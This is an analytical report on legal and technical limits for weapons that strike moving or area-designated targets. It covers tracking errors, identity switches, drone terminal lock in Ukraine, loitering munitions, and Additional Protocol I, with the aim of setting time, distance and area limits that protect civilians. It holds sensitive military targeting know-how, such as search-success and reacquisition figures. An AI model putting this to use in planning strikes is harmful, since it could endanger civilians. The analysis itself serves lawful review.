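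The committee then considered how the weapon finds the target again at the end. In its model, the search begins at the predicted position and spreads outwards. It succeeds if the target is within the sensor's view and the sensor does not first misidentify a false contact as the target. The committee looked for the reporting intervals and accuracies at which the search succeeds in 90% of cases.

The density of false contacts largely determines the result because of the second condition. A good aircraft sensor, which the committee assumed could detect the target from about 10 nautical miles (19 km), covers so much ground that the target is practically always in view. The attack can then fail only if the sensor or its operator mistakes another object for the target. The number of other objects encountered before the target is roughly their density times the area already searched, the same product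 as in the worst-case model.

The committee compared three arrangements for a target moving at 40 knots (about 21 m/s). In the first two, the false contacts are 3,000 ft (about 900 m) apart.

| How the weapon finds the target again | A new report at least every | Accurate to | Arriving less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launching aircraft has a good sensor and rejects 80% of false contacts | 75 s | 500 ft (150 m) | 5 s late |
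| The weapon has a simple seeker that cannot tell the target from a false contact | 30 s | 500 ft (150 m) | 2.5 s late |
| The weapon does not look for the target and steers to the reported position, with a warhead effective to 200 ft (60 m) | 5 s | 70 ft (21 m) | 1 s late |

In the third arrangement, the density of false contacts does not affect whether the weapon succeeds, because the weapon does not choose between objects and only has to land close enough to the target. In the running example, the vehicle at full speed would be outside a 60 m circle after 2.7 s in either the desert or the town. Density still matters for anyone else near the aim point, but the committee was not measuring that.

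The simple seeker's 30 s is longer than one would expect from the worst-case model. Counting the 2.5 s of lateness, a target at 40 knots could be about 820 m from its last reported position, and a circle of that size would typically contain one or two false contacts. The committee still arrived at 90%, mainly because a computer can use a series of reports to predict where the target is heading. This works only if all the reports come from the same object.

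The committee also found that a simple seeker has to recognise and reject 60 or 70% of false contacts before the demands on reporting relax much. The worst-case model suggests that this is because area grows with the square of distance. A sensor that rejects a fifth of the similar vehicles increases the acceptable radius by only 12%. Rejecting four fifths more than doubles the radius, but in the running example that lengthens the limit only to 7 s in the town and 265 s in the desert. For a designation in the town to hold for 60 s, the sensor would have to reject about 99.6% of the vehicles that count as similar.

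The committee's intervals are meant to let a designer hit the target nine times out of ten, so a reviewer should not take them as safe limits. For the aircraft with the good sensor, the remaining failures are cases in which the sensor or the pilot picks out something else. A 90% success rate can therefore mean mistaking another object for the target one time in ten, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the other objects are.

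The town in the running example, where the nearest similar vehicle is on average 160 m away, is also outside the range for which the committee thought a system practical. The committee judged the requirements fairly easy to meet where false contacts are at least 3,000 ft apart, and designing for distances under 1,500 ft (460 m) prohibitively expensive. In a military convoy, which it mentions as an important case, vehicles may be 150 ft (46 m) apart. Instead of one design for every environment, the National Research Council suggested software that would predict the chance of success for a particular target at a particular time. The software was meant to help commanders hit more targets, but they could also use its predictions to judge when a designation no longer holds.

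### Analyses since 2000

The committee called crewed aircraft the only feasible way at the time to hit a moving target, but drones with video links now do this routinely. Recognition software has also improved, so sensors confuse fewer objects with the target, though neither change affects how far a vehicle can drive in a minute.

CBO used a similar approach in 2007 to simulate a radar satellite tracking a vehicle that moves at random at 10 m/s near similar-looking vehicles. Uncertainty about the vehicle's position and speed builds up until the computer can no longer tell it from the others. On average, the system kept track of the right vehicle for less than four minutes, or five to six minutes with a radar antenna two and a half times as large. CBO considered this generally too short for strike aircraft to find the target. These times are close to the 280 s that Cannon's missile needs.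 Satellites in low orbit also pass out of view quickly, so the figures do not apply to a drone that stays overhead.

The intervals CBO suggests between observations also vary with the target. A division takes an hour and a half or longer to carry out a manoeuvre, so a look every 10 to 30 minutes may be enough. A single missile launcher can stop and start easily and get mixed up with other vehicles, so it may need a look every 10 seconds.

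Other later work concerns nuclear forces. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) describes the "area of uncertainty" that grows as a missile launcher keeps driving during an incoming warhead's 14-minute flight. This growth protects the launcher. *Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021), an MIT thesis, modelled how uncertain an attacker would be about the position of such launchers, and concluded that tracking them from space would take 50 or more satellites and that cheap countermeasures could defeat the tracking. Both studies confirm that a moving vehicle's position is hard to keep up to date, but neither repeats the committee's three cases with modern sensors. A reviewer who needs current figures for a particular weapon would have to ask for its test data.

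### Position updates that nobody looks at

Many weapons can receive new positions during the flight, and each update restarts the delay from the latest observation. If a report arrives every 10 s, the vehicle in the running example is never more than 170 m from its last reported position. In the desert, the expected number of other similar vehicles within that distance is 0.0009. The total over the 28 intervals of a 280 s flight is 0.025, compared with 0.56 without updates. In the town, the expected number is 0.9 in every interval, so nearly every new report could belong to a different vehicle. Once the system has attached a wrong report to the track, later updates guide the weapon more accurately to the wrong vehicle.

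Whether an update extends the operator's choice therefore depends first on how the system determines that the new report concerns the same vehicle. As with the tanks that scattered before the drone swarm arrived, continuous observation is good evidence, but finding something similar near the expected place is not. The National Research Council expected people to do much of this work, with crewed stations creating and identifying the tracks, because ground targets are harder to identify than aircraft.

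Cannon's briefing contains both versions. In one, an observer keeps a laser on the vehicle and the missile flies to the reflected spot, so a person is involved until impact. In the other, a drone sends the updates, the missile's own sensors find the target at the end, and the only person involved after launch is at the drone's ground station. Both versions reduce the error, and a test that recorded only whether the missile hit the intended vehicle might score them equally. But in the second version, only the person at the ground station could notice a bus pulling up beside the vehicle.

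An advocate of automatic updates could answer that the operator chose this tank, that the updates show it is still the same tank, and that a person watching the same data would add nothing. For a tank in the desert this is mostly right, because its position is the first fact to go out of date. With automatic updates, the designation can hold beyond about two minutes, until the next fact it depends on goes out of date.

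Position updates are not enough for the requisitioned truck, because they cannot show that the soldiers have handed it back. A person who looks at a picture during the weapon's flight could at least notice a change of driver or a family getting in.

Watching the target during the 240 s flight also lets a person check it without adding the delay that a check before launch would. The relevant interval then runs from the person's last chance to stop the weapon until impact. If that is 10 s, people and vehicles have 10 s to change unseen instead of 280 s.

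A time limit for a moving target can use two clocks. One measures the age of the last position report and restarts with every update that reliably belongs to the designated vehicle. The other measures the time since a person last judged the target and its surroundings, and only a new human judgement restarts it. The weapon must not strike once either clock reaches its limit. With only the first clock, a weapon that received an update every 10 s would never time out and could pursue a vehicle for hours after a single human judgement.

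## How far a tracked target may move, and when the track is broken

If a sensor observes a vehicle continuously, each position update almost certainly belongs to the vehicle the operator designated, even after 280 s, when the vehicle may be kilometres away. At 30 pictures a second, a vehicle driving at 15 m/s moves half a metre between pictures. That is less than its own length, so no other vehicle can have taken its place.

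The designation travels with the object, so if identity were all that mattered, a tracked target would need no distance limit.

### What distance still changes

Suppose an operator marks a tank in an open field, and a drone films it without a gap while it drives 2.7 km to a town in three minutes. It is certainly the same tank and still a military objective, but the operator weighed the likely civilian harm from a strike in the field. The operator never considered the people on the pavement beside the tank in the town, and the track contains no information about them.

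A distance limit for a tracked target helps keep this judgement about the surroundings valid. A reviewer can derive the limit from the area somebody has checked. If the operator looked at everything within 500 m of the tank, and the weapon's effects reach 50 m, those effects stay within the checked area until the tank has moved 450 m, which takes 30 s at full speed. Pedestrians walk about 40 m in that time, so the checked area will also have changed somewhat since the operator saw it.

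A time limit is still necessary because a distance limit does not protect a bus that stops beside a parked tank. But a time limit that suits a parked tank may be too long for a tank that drives towards a market.

Both limits can be wider if the operator can still stop the weapon and has a live picture that shows enough of the target and its surroundings. A camera zoomed in on the tank gives good evidence of its identity but very little about what is behind the next wall.

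### How a tracker loses an object or swaps it

In a common type of tracker, a detector draws a box around everything in each picture that looks like a vehicle. The software predicts where each vehicle it is already tracking should be and compares the predictions with the new boxes. It scores every possible pairing by position, movement and often appearance, then chooses the set of pairings with the best total score. A box that matches no tracked vehicle gets a new identity number. If no box matches a tracked vehicle, the software keeps that vehicle in memory for a while before deleting it. The drone-video tracker in *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (Chou, Bui and colleagues, 2026) deletes a vehicle after 30 missed pictures, or one second of video.

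Smoke, a building, a bridge or anything else that interrupts the view can break the track, as can a turn by the drone that takes the target out of the picture. The tracker can also confuse similar vehicles that drive close together, even in full view. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, traced most lost identities in their videos to long periods out of sight and drastic changes in camera viewpoint.

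When the vehicle reappears, the software may give it a new number. A weapon following the old number then has no target, and this loss can be detected. The software may instead attach the old number to a different vehicle. The weapon then follows that vehicle, and nothing in the system indicates an error. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026), which concerns drones filmed from other drones, describes such results as "incorrect but visually plausible". Chou and colleagues set their matching threshold on the principle that a wrong match between similar neighbours is worse than a missed one. The case for preferring a missed match is much stronger for a weapon than for traffic monitoring.

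### Identity switches and identity F1

An identity switch occurs when the tracker's number for an object changes although the object is the same. Identity F1, or IDF1, compares whole tracks. The evaluator pairs each real object with at most one of the tracker's numbers, in the way that gives the best overall agreement, and calculates:

IDF1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false + missed)

"Correct" counts the boxes that carry the paired number, "false" counts the tracker's other boxes, and "missed" counts the appearances of real objects that have no correct box. If a car is in view for 100 pictures and the tracker gives it a new number after 60, then 60 boxes are correct, 40 are false and 40 appearances are missed, so the IDF1 is 60%. If the change comes after 95 pictures, the IDF1 is 95%, although both cases contain one identity switch.

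Neither measure distinguishes a vehicle that gets a new number from one that takes over another vehicle's number. In a weapon, the first error would usually prevent a strike, and the second would usually cause a strike on the wrong vehicle. A reviewer would need separate counts of the two errors.

### Results on drone video

Researchers usually test trackers on two public collections of drone video, VisDrone and UAVDT. Both show mainly city streets and traffic, filmed mostly while the drone hovered or cruised slowly. For a third collection, DynUAV, Ye and colleagues flew a small commercial drone at 80 to 120 m with deliberate turns, orbits and zooms, partly at night, and ran 11 trackers on the videos. *Tracking the Unstable* (2025) and *JitTrack* (Shan and Zhang, 2026) each present a new tracker and test it on the two older collections.

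| Videos | Tracker | IDF1 | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDrone | *Tracking the Unstable* | 61.4% | 1,063 |
| VisDrone | Shan and Zhang | 53.1% | 907 |
| UAVDT | *Tracking the Unstable* | 74.7% | 272 |
| UAVDT | Shan and Zhang | 68.1% | 212 |
| UAVDT | Chou and colleagues | 37.9% | 172 |
| DynUAV | 11 trackers tested by Ye and colleagues | 58–75% | 256–6,452 |

On both older collections, the tracker with the fewest identity switches also has the lowest IDF1. Shan and Zhang explain that this can happen because a tracker that misses many objects has fewer chances to mix them up. So a supplier who quotes only a low number of switches may have a poor detector.

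The scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. ByteTrack, an older tracker, gets an IDF1 of 59.1% on UAVDT in Shan and Zhang's comparison but 36.6% in Chou and colleagues' comparison. The two teams fed it different detections, so the last UAVDT row in the table is not comparable with the other two.

An IDF1 of 75% does not mean that a weapon would follow the wrong vehicle a quarter of the time, because the score covers every object in the videos, including vehicles only tens of pixels in size, and falls whenever the detector misses one. A weapon in its final approach follows one object for a short time, and that object grows larger in the image. On the other hand, the drivers in these videos have no reason to hide, and nobody lays smoke.

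Shan and Zhang also ran a test closer to the task of following one designated object. A drone had to follow one person while another walked back and forth in front of them. The older tracker failed in all ten flights because it switched identities, and the new one succeeded in nine. With only ten flights, nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

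### After the object has been out of sight

Chou and colleagues show five vehicles that disappear from view in the UAVDT dataset. Four kept their identity after passing behind a tree, a van, a traffic-light board and a toll-station roof. The fifth was out of sight for 50 frames, about 1.7 s, and came back with a new number because the software had deleted the old one after a second. They also ran six trackers on two videos in which three vehicles pass under a bridge. In each video only two trackers preserved all three identities, and in the second video three trackers changed all of them.

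Six vehicles are too few to estimate a rate. *The generator is the tracker* (2026) uses a larger sample of 383 cases in which a person disappears from a dance video and returns. The test is hard because the dancers look much alike. When the software detected the person again, it assigned the right identity in 38–47% of cases after gaps of 9 to 48 frames, and in 27–31% after gaps of 49 to 150 frames.

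Vehicles can be easier to track. *ReWorld-Track* (2026) tests software that follows vehicles across six cameras and predicts where each will appear next. After a gap of 8.8 s, the software recovered 88% of the vehicles, compared with 67% for a method without such predictions. A second viewpoint can also fill gaps. In *VL-UniTrack* (2026), which combines a drone's camera with one on the ground, the best tracker had a precision score of 0.96 on videos in which the target left a camera's view, but 0.77 when something hid it completely.

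After a long gap the predicted position is of little use, and the software has to rely on appearance. Bilbis, Baisa and Jayavel (2026), in *VisDrone-ReID*, tested this on 30,160 pictures of people and vehicles cut from drone video. For each picture, the software picked the most similar of the others, which showed the same object in 90 to 92% of cases, depending on the software. This was easier than finding a target again after a real loss, because the other pictures came from the same flight, sometimes from only ten video frames away. Software trained on a different collection, of people, scored 75%, so a good score on one kind of image is a poor guide to performance on another.

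Every picture in that test also had a correct match somewhere in the collection. When a weapon loses its target, there may be no correct match to find, since the vehicle may be in a garage while others like it drive past. In *ReWorld-Track*, software set to reacquire 96% of the vehicles made false matches in 3.2% of cases when it could reject every candidate, and in 30.3% when it could not.

### Stop, ask or search again

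A weapon that loses its target can abandon the attack, ask the operator or look for the target itself.

Abandoning the attack when the track breaks is the easiest rule to check, and it never transfers the designation to another object. It also stops the most strikes, because in a town a vehicle passes behind something every few seconds, and an enemy who knows the rule can end an attack with a smoke grenade. A flying munition has to come down somewhere, so the rule must also include a safe place for it to go or a way to disarm it.

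If the weapon asks the operator, the operator can also notice what has changed around the vehicle. The US directive offers the same choice, to end the engagement or obtain new operator input, when a weapon cannot keep to its limits. But a person cannot answer within the second or so that most losses last, and may just confirm the candidate the software has highlighted. A display that shows all the candidates would be better. Asking also requires a working link, which jamming often cuts. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable emit no radio signal to jam, and *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Where a cable is practical, it is harder to claim that nobody could have asked the operator.

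Any tracker finds its target again after a missed picture, so it is hard to avoid letting the software do this after brief losses. The gap needs a limit, which a reviewer can calculate as for an untracked vehicle, except that the starting position is now almost exact. If the acceptable number of other similar vehicles within reach is still 0.1, the limit is about 3.8 s in the town and 119 s in the desert. The one-second memory of Chou and colleagues' tracker is well inside both limits. The 8.8 s gap in *ReWorld-Track* would be too long for the town, where about 0.55 other similar vehicles would be within reach.

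These limits apply to a single gap, but the risk accumulates with each one. If the vehicle passes behind five buildings and each gap uses the whole allowance, the chance that another similar vehicle was within reach at least once is about 40%. The allowance should cover the whole approach, with each gap using part of it.

A defensible rule would combine the options. The software could reacquire the target if some of the allowance remains and only one visible object could be the lost vehicle. Otherwise it must refer the decision to the operator, and abandon the attack if it cannot reach the operator. Reacquiring the target would not reset the time since a person last judged the surroundings.

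### When reacquisition is a new selection

When the software loses track of the vehicle the operator designated, it looks for that vehicle among the candidate objects. If position, speed and elapsed time leave only one possibility, the software has found the vehicle the operator chose, and the designation still holds. If they leave several, the software's ranking determines which one the weapon strikes. The software is then selecting a target from a class of similar objects, and if nobody supervises the weapon, it is an autonomous weapon system for that strike under the ICRC's definition.

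This line depends on how many objects could pass the tracker's test. Half a metre from the last position there is room for one vehicle, but 500 m away in the town there may be eight. The operation is the same at both distances, because a tracker matches boxes to identities in every picture and so "selects" 30 times a second. The transition is gradual, so a rule has to set a threshold somewhere, as speed limits do.

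A better objection is that some objects are recognisable after any gap, so the length of the gap cannot be decisive in principle. If a system finds a truck an hour later by a distinctive burn mark on its roof, it is still carrying out the operator's choice. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026) calls stored appearance the only reliable cue after a long gap, but in practice most military vehicles of one type look alike from above. A supplier who relies on this exception should have to show that the feature is unique among the vehicles nearby and that the sensor can see it.

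A hit on the designated vehicle does not prove that the operator's choice determined the outcome. If software picks one of four identical trucks at random, it will hit the designated one a quarter of the time. Tests should therefore record how many candidates the software had to choose from, as well as what it hit.

### Drones in Ukraine that finish without a link

Ukrainian drones are the best-known current case of a weapon that completes an attack on a marked target alone. The operator marks a target on the video, and software steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, described this "target lock" to Business Insider, and the Spanish outlet El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays his account. He said many drones have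 the function, which covers the last seconds of the flight. Steep dives can also break the link to the Hornet attack drone, which communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal.

Other accounts broadly agree. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 for small short-range drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. A news report, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, counts dozens of such systems, some in thousands of drones, and adds that Russia also uses the technology. Industry figures told its reporters that the software often still needs improvement and that performance depends on battlefield conditions. Their admission carries some weight because they have a commercial reason to say the opposite.

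"The last seconds" is vague, and a reviewer would want a number. In five seconds, for example, a vehicle at 15 m/s moves 75 m. While the lock holds, this movement hardly affects which object the drone strikes, though a person could step into the road in that time and the operator could do nothing. If the lock broke at the start of the five seconds and the software searched again, the expected number of other similar vehicles within reach would be about 0.18 in the town, already more than the 0.1 allowed above, and negligible in the desert.

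Much depends on what the software does when it loses the image, and public descriptions differ. Zhluktenko describes a drone that keeps following what the operator marked. A speaker in the news report says one guidance system also has "its own memory bank", which may mean that it stores the target's appearance to find it again. The defence ministry goes further in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), describing software that analyses live video in the final phase to identify military equipment. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports that the ministry also says one drone, the LITAVR, has a guidance system that "identifies the target". That phrase could mean confirming the marked object or finding any object of the right type.

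The clearest case of the second kind may be Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when Ukraine launched drones from trucks near Russian air bases and claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. UNIAN relays Ukraine's statement that drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. If that is accurate, the operators had designated something close to an area and a target profile. This was less of a problem on a military airfield, where any warplane is a lawful target, than it would be over a road, where the same software would raise all the problems of mistaken identity.

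This ambiguity explains a dispute over whether to call these weapons autonomous. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign paper that links to a New York Times Magazine report of 31 December 2025, counts Ukraine as a place where autonomous weapons are already in use. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. Both can be right if they are describing different drones, or the same drone before and after it loses its lock.

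Most of these accounts originate with people who have a stake in the technology, and the hit rates that units or manufacturers quote need particular care. When the link fails, the attacking drone stops sending pictures, so somebody else has to observe which vehicle it struck, usually with a second drone. Strikes that nobody observed may be left out of the count or recorded as successes. A rate that counts any destroyed vehicle as a success also doesn't show how often the drone hit the one the operator had marked. To work that out, a reviewer would need to compare the operator's last picture with the observer's video of the impact for every launch, including misses.

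## How large a designated area may be

With some weapons, the operator designates only an area and a target profile. These weapons start with the kind of search that other software begins only after losing its target, when it looks for anything similar nearby. The number of objects that may fit the profile grows with the size of the area and the time the weapon is active.

### Counting what the weapon may meet

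If similar vehicles are scattered at random and drive in random directions, the number a weapon can expect to meet is:

expected objects = density × area + density × average speed × perimeter × duration ÷ π

The first part is the number of vehicles present when the weapon becomes active, and the second part is the number that enter later. The division by π accounts for direction. Half the vehicles near the boundary are heading outwards. The others mostly cross at an angle, so on average only 2/π of their speed, about 64%, is perpendicular to the boundary. Multiplying 2/π by the half that are heading inwards gives 1/π.

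The desert in the running example has 0.01 similar vehicles per square kilometre, driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h), so about 0.17 vehicles per hour enter an area across each kilometre of its boundary. A square with 1 km sides has 4 km of boundary, so about 0.7 vehicles enter it in an hour.

| Search area | At activation | Within 1 minute | Within 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km square, desert | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
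| 10 km square, desert | 1 | 1.1 | 8 |
| 1 km square, town | 10 | 21 | 700 |

If 0.7 other similar vehicles are expected to enter the small desert square within the hour, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. A weapon whose sensor covers only part of the area at a time will miss some of the vehicles that enter. The expected number is still the right starting point for a legal review, because the operator cannot know which vehicles the weapon will miss.

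Neither a limit on area nor a limit on time is therefore enough by itself. A weapon allowed to search the 1 km square for a whole day can be expected to encounter about 17 similar vehicles. A weapon allowed to search a square with sides of 100 km for only one minute could encounter about 101, nearly all of them there from the start.

A shorter timeout helps less as the area grows. In the 1 km square, as many vehicles enter in the first 52 seconds as were there at activation. In the 10 km square this takes almost nine minutes. Shortening the timeout from an hour to a minute therefore reduces the total number of vehicles, counting those there at activation and those that enter later, about thirtyfold in the small square but only sevenfold in the large one. For very large areas, only a smaller area or a narrower profile reduces the number much.

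The 52 seconds are also the average time a moving vehicle spends in the small square. If the operator chose the square because observers had seen an enemy vehicle driving there, that vehicle will probably have left within a minute or two, and anything the weapon finds an hour later is almost certainly something else.

The earlier sections used 0.1 other similar vehicles as an illustrative acceptable number. With the same number, the desert allows these combinations:

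| Side of the square | Longest active time |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 87 minutes |
| 500 m | 17 minutes |
| 1 km | 8 minutes |
| 2 km | 2.6 minutes |
| 3 km | 17 seconds |
| more than 3.2 km | none |

In the town, the largest area that could be designated is a square with 100 m sides, and it could stay active only for an instant. A square with 50 m sides could stay active for about 8 seconds.

The shape of the area matters too. A strip 10 km long and 100 m wide covers one square kilometre, like the small square, but its boundary is five times as long, so in the desert about 3.5 vehicles would enter it in an hour instead of 0.7. If the strip follows a road, even 3.5 is too low, since vehicles on roads do not drive in random directions. Counting the traffic on each road that crosses the boundary would be better. Three roads that each bring in 20 vehicles an hour add 60 an hour, however small the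 area is.

### How the description changes the acceptable area

The density in the formula includes only objects that the weapon would accept as targets, so it depends on the target profile. Suppose that 0.01 vehicles per square kilometre look like a tank to the sensor, but 0.1 look like some kind of military vehicle. The largest square that keeps the expected number at 0.1 then has sides of 3.2 km with the tank profile and 1 km with the broader one.

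At the other extreme, if only one object in the world fitted the description, the weapon could search an ocean without confusing it with another. But the operator would not know where the strike would happen or who would be nearby.

Weapons that search for targets have been moving towards broader target descriptions. A 2023 post on the ICRC's blog contrasts the earliest loitering munitions, which mainly sought radars, with newer ones such as the Russian Lancet-3, which can attack various kinds of object, some of them perhaps not military by nature. Of the 24 loitering munitions covered in the post, 14 have profiles for attacking people, though a weapon with such a profile may still rely on a person to select its targets. In a town with 5,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, a 14 m by 14 m square holds one person on average. If the profile were simply "a person", no useful search area would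 be small enough.

### Three weapons that search

Three existing or former designs show how area, duration and profile can trade off against each other. None requires the operator to pick out an individual target.

| | Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Harpy loitering munition | Close-in defensive gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Sea around the expected position of a ship, up to several hundred miles away | Wide area, within a range of 500 km | Air close to the ship that carries it |
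| Duration | The last part of a flight of up to about half an hour | At least 2.7 hours, perhaps nine | As long as the crew leaves it in automatic mode |
| Target type | Ships | Radars that are transmitting | Incoming missiles |
| Person after activation | Cannot intervene | Cannot intervene | Supervises and can switch it off |

The US Navy had the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in the 1980s and withdrew it in the 1990s. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a technical history of the missile family, the crew fired the missile in the general direction of the target. Some distance short of the target's expected position, the missile began to fly a winding pattern, searching for radar transmissions and using its own radar to lock on to a ship.

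The crew usually had a particular ship in mind, but the missile had no way of making sure it found that ship. A ship could sail nearly 30 km during the missile's half-hour flight and end up anywhere in about 2,400 square kilometres of sea. The U.S. Naval Institute gives this movement and the difficulty of identifying ships at several hundred miles as two reasons for the missile's short service life.

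*Tomahawk Part 2*, a post on the hobbyist blog Naval Gazing, reports a 1980s simulation in which crews fired 139 Tomahawk missiles. Seventeen hit the intended ship, though the Navy had wanted 90% to do so. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships, and the remaining 61 presumably hit nothing. These figures are second-hand, and one simulation is weak evidence about other seas, but the pattern is what one would expect when the area is large and many ships fit the target profile.

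The number of wrong hits depends on what the crews had designated. If they chose one ship, 61 of the 78 hits were on the wrong one. If they chose "enemy warships in this stretch of sea", only the 8 hits on neutral ships were wrong, about one in ten. The blog takes the more generous view and calls it "not a bad performance at all" that half the missiles hit an enemy ship. A legal reviewer would have to ask which designation the crew made before launch, and should not accept a broader one offered only afterwards.

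A shorter timeout would have done little for this missile. With merchant ships moving at 15 knots, it would take more than an hour and a half for as many new ships to enter an area of that size as were there at the start, and the missile searched for much less time. A narrower target profile would have helped more. The blog mentions the obvious method, making the missile look for the radar signal characteristic of the intended ship, but this works only while the ship is transmitting.

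The Harpy is a loitering munition that Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds to find and destroy air-defence radars. According to IAI, crews can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location". IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it "fully autonomous and independent" and advertises extended loitering, but gives no figure for endurance or search area.

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, divide the Harpy's maximum range of 500 km by its top speed of 185 km/h and get at least 2.7 hours in the air. By the same method, they get about four and a half minutes for the HARM homing missile. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, puts the Harpy's time over an area at up to nine hours.

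The HARM, a homing missile, and the Harpy, a loitering munition, look for the same kind of signal. Scharre and Horowitz argue that a loitering munition's sensor may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's, and that the main technical differences are flight time and the area covered. A homing missile fired with no target in view will probably run out of fuel and fail, so the crew has to know of a specific target first. The same is true of a sensor-fuzed submunition, because it searches only a small patch of ground. These limits on fuel and search area are physical, so they need no programming and no software fault can remove them. If a designer adds endurance, the fuel limit no longer restricts the weapon in this way, and the operator needs another limit.

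The Harpy's target profile keeps the choice fairly specific, because few civilian objects emit the signals of an air-defence radar, and such a radar is a military objective by nature. A ground radar often stands still while it transmits, so few will enter the area during the search. But a radar that switches on anywhere in the area changes the count just as one that drives in does. Duration therefore matters for a weapon that searches for signals, even when nothing moves.

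The Harpy's target profile contains no information about a radar's surroundings. An operator who launches it without knowing where the radars are cannot have checked who is near them. The people nearby can also change during its nine-hour flight, for example as a school fills and empties. Launching it this way may be acceptable over a large, uninhabited area. If the area contains villages, the operator would have to know that a strike on a radar anywhere in it, at any time during the flight, would be lawful.

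Warships carry automatic close-in guns that shoot down missiles in the last moments of their approach. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that most navies have them and that broad definitions of autonomous weapons include them. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, Tom Watts writes that the Royal Navy rotates Phalanx guns between its own ships and those of its support fleet, and that British air-defence systems have operated within set control parameters for decades.

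The crew has no time to choose each missile, so it chooses when to switch the gun to automatic mode and relies on the target profile and the gun's short range. The profile can include how an incoming missile moves as well as what it is. Few other things fly fast and low towards a warship, so the density of objects that fit the profile is very low, and the crew can leave the gun active for longer than would be acceptable over a road.

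The crew is also on site and, unlike a Harpy crew, can disable the hardware if the software fails. Scharre and Horowitz point out that the crew may not be able to stop a first mistaken engagement but can prevent later ones this way. They count at least 30 countries that use or develop supervised defensive weapons of this kind, including larger missile-defence systems.

The ICRC (2016) thinks a legal review may find the outcome predictable enough for a stationary system that does one task against a limited type of target, for a limited time and in uncluttered surroundings. The review may reach a very different conclusion about a mobile weapon with several tasks in a cluttered area. Defensive use does not guarantee that the choice of target stays specific. The friendly-fire incidents with Patriot batteries in 2003 happened with crews present. A short-range gun covers less airspace, so a friendly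 aircraft is less likely to enter it, but one that approaches in the wrong way may still fit the target profile.

### Separate targets in one town

Since 1977, the law of armed conflict has limited the area an attacker may treat as a single target. Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I prohibits, as indiscriminate, bombardment that treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as one when they are in a city, town, village or other area with a similar concentration of civilians. If an army has a depot in the north of a town, a radar in the east and a barracks in the south, its enemy may attack each of them, subject to the other rules, but may not attack the whole town as one target.

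The provision responds to area bombing, in which aircraft covered a whole district with bombs to hit the few military objectives in it. A weapon that searches an area instead strikes individual objects and may leave the streets between them untouched. Does the provision cover a commander who draws a boundary around a town and sends in a munition with the target profile "military truck"?

There is a reasonable case that the rule does not apply. The Protocol uses the word "bombardment", and the harm behind the rule came from explosives falling between the objectives. A munition that hits only trucks does not cause that harm. The opposing argument is that the commander has made one decision about many separate objects without looking at any of them, and that the rule forbids this.

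Even on the narrower reading of the provision, the commander cannot treat all the trucks in the town as a single objective and weigh the combined military advantage of destroying them against the civilian harm. Each truck needs its own justification, unless several of them really belong together. Article 51 also prohibits attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A searching weapon could break these rules without breaking the one on separate objectives.

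The Protocol does not specify how far apart objectives must be to count as separate. One sensible reading is that they are separate if the attacker could strike each without striking the others. On that reading, better precision makes the limit stricter, because an attacker with accurate weapons can individually strike objectives that a bomber crew in 1943 could not. A designated area in a town should then be no larger than the ground around one objective.

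Article 51(5)(a) does not apply in a desert or on the open sea, where there is no concentration of civilians. It also sets no time limit, so a boundary drawn tightly round one depot would satisfy it whether the weapon stayed active for a minute or a week.

### Three scenarios from UNIDIR

UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) is a collection of cases on which lawyers and officers can test such limits. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) It describes an invented war between two states, Alpha and Beta, and a second conflict between Alpha and an armed group. Its 43 scenarios are set on land, at sea and in the air. Each comes with legal questions and with circumstances that users can vary from favourable to adverse. The compendium provides no answers, as UNIDIR's *Navigating international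 humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) stresses, so the judgements below are not UNIDIR's.

In the scenario "Urban complex targeting", Alpha's troops face three adjacent apartment buildings. They believe the buildings contain a command post, two infantry platoons on the middle floors and an anti-tank team higher up. Their orders allow attacks on identified military objectives and combatants but not area-wide strikes.

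If Alpha's weapons can strike a single firing position, the designation should cover that position, even though a commander might call the three buildings one objective because the command post directs a single defence. The platoons, the team and the command post are on particular floors, and in some variants civilians are still on the lower ones. A box round all three buildings with the profile "person at a window" would be a far larger designation, even if the box were only 100 m wide, and other occupants might also fit the profile.

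This problem gets worse over time. In the adverse variant, soldiers move quickly between floors and buildings, and smoke is expected to reduce visibility over the coming hour. A floor that scouts confirmed empty may have people on it a few minutes later, and the weapon's sensor would be less able to detect them.

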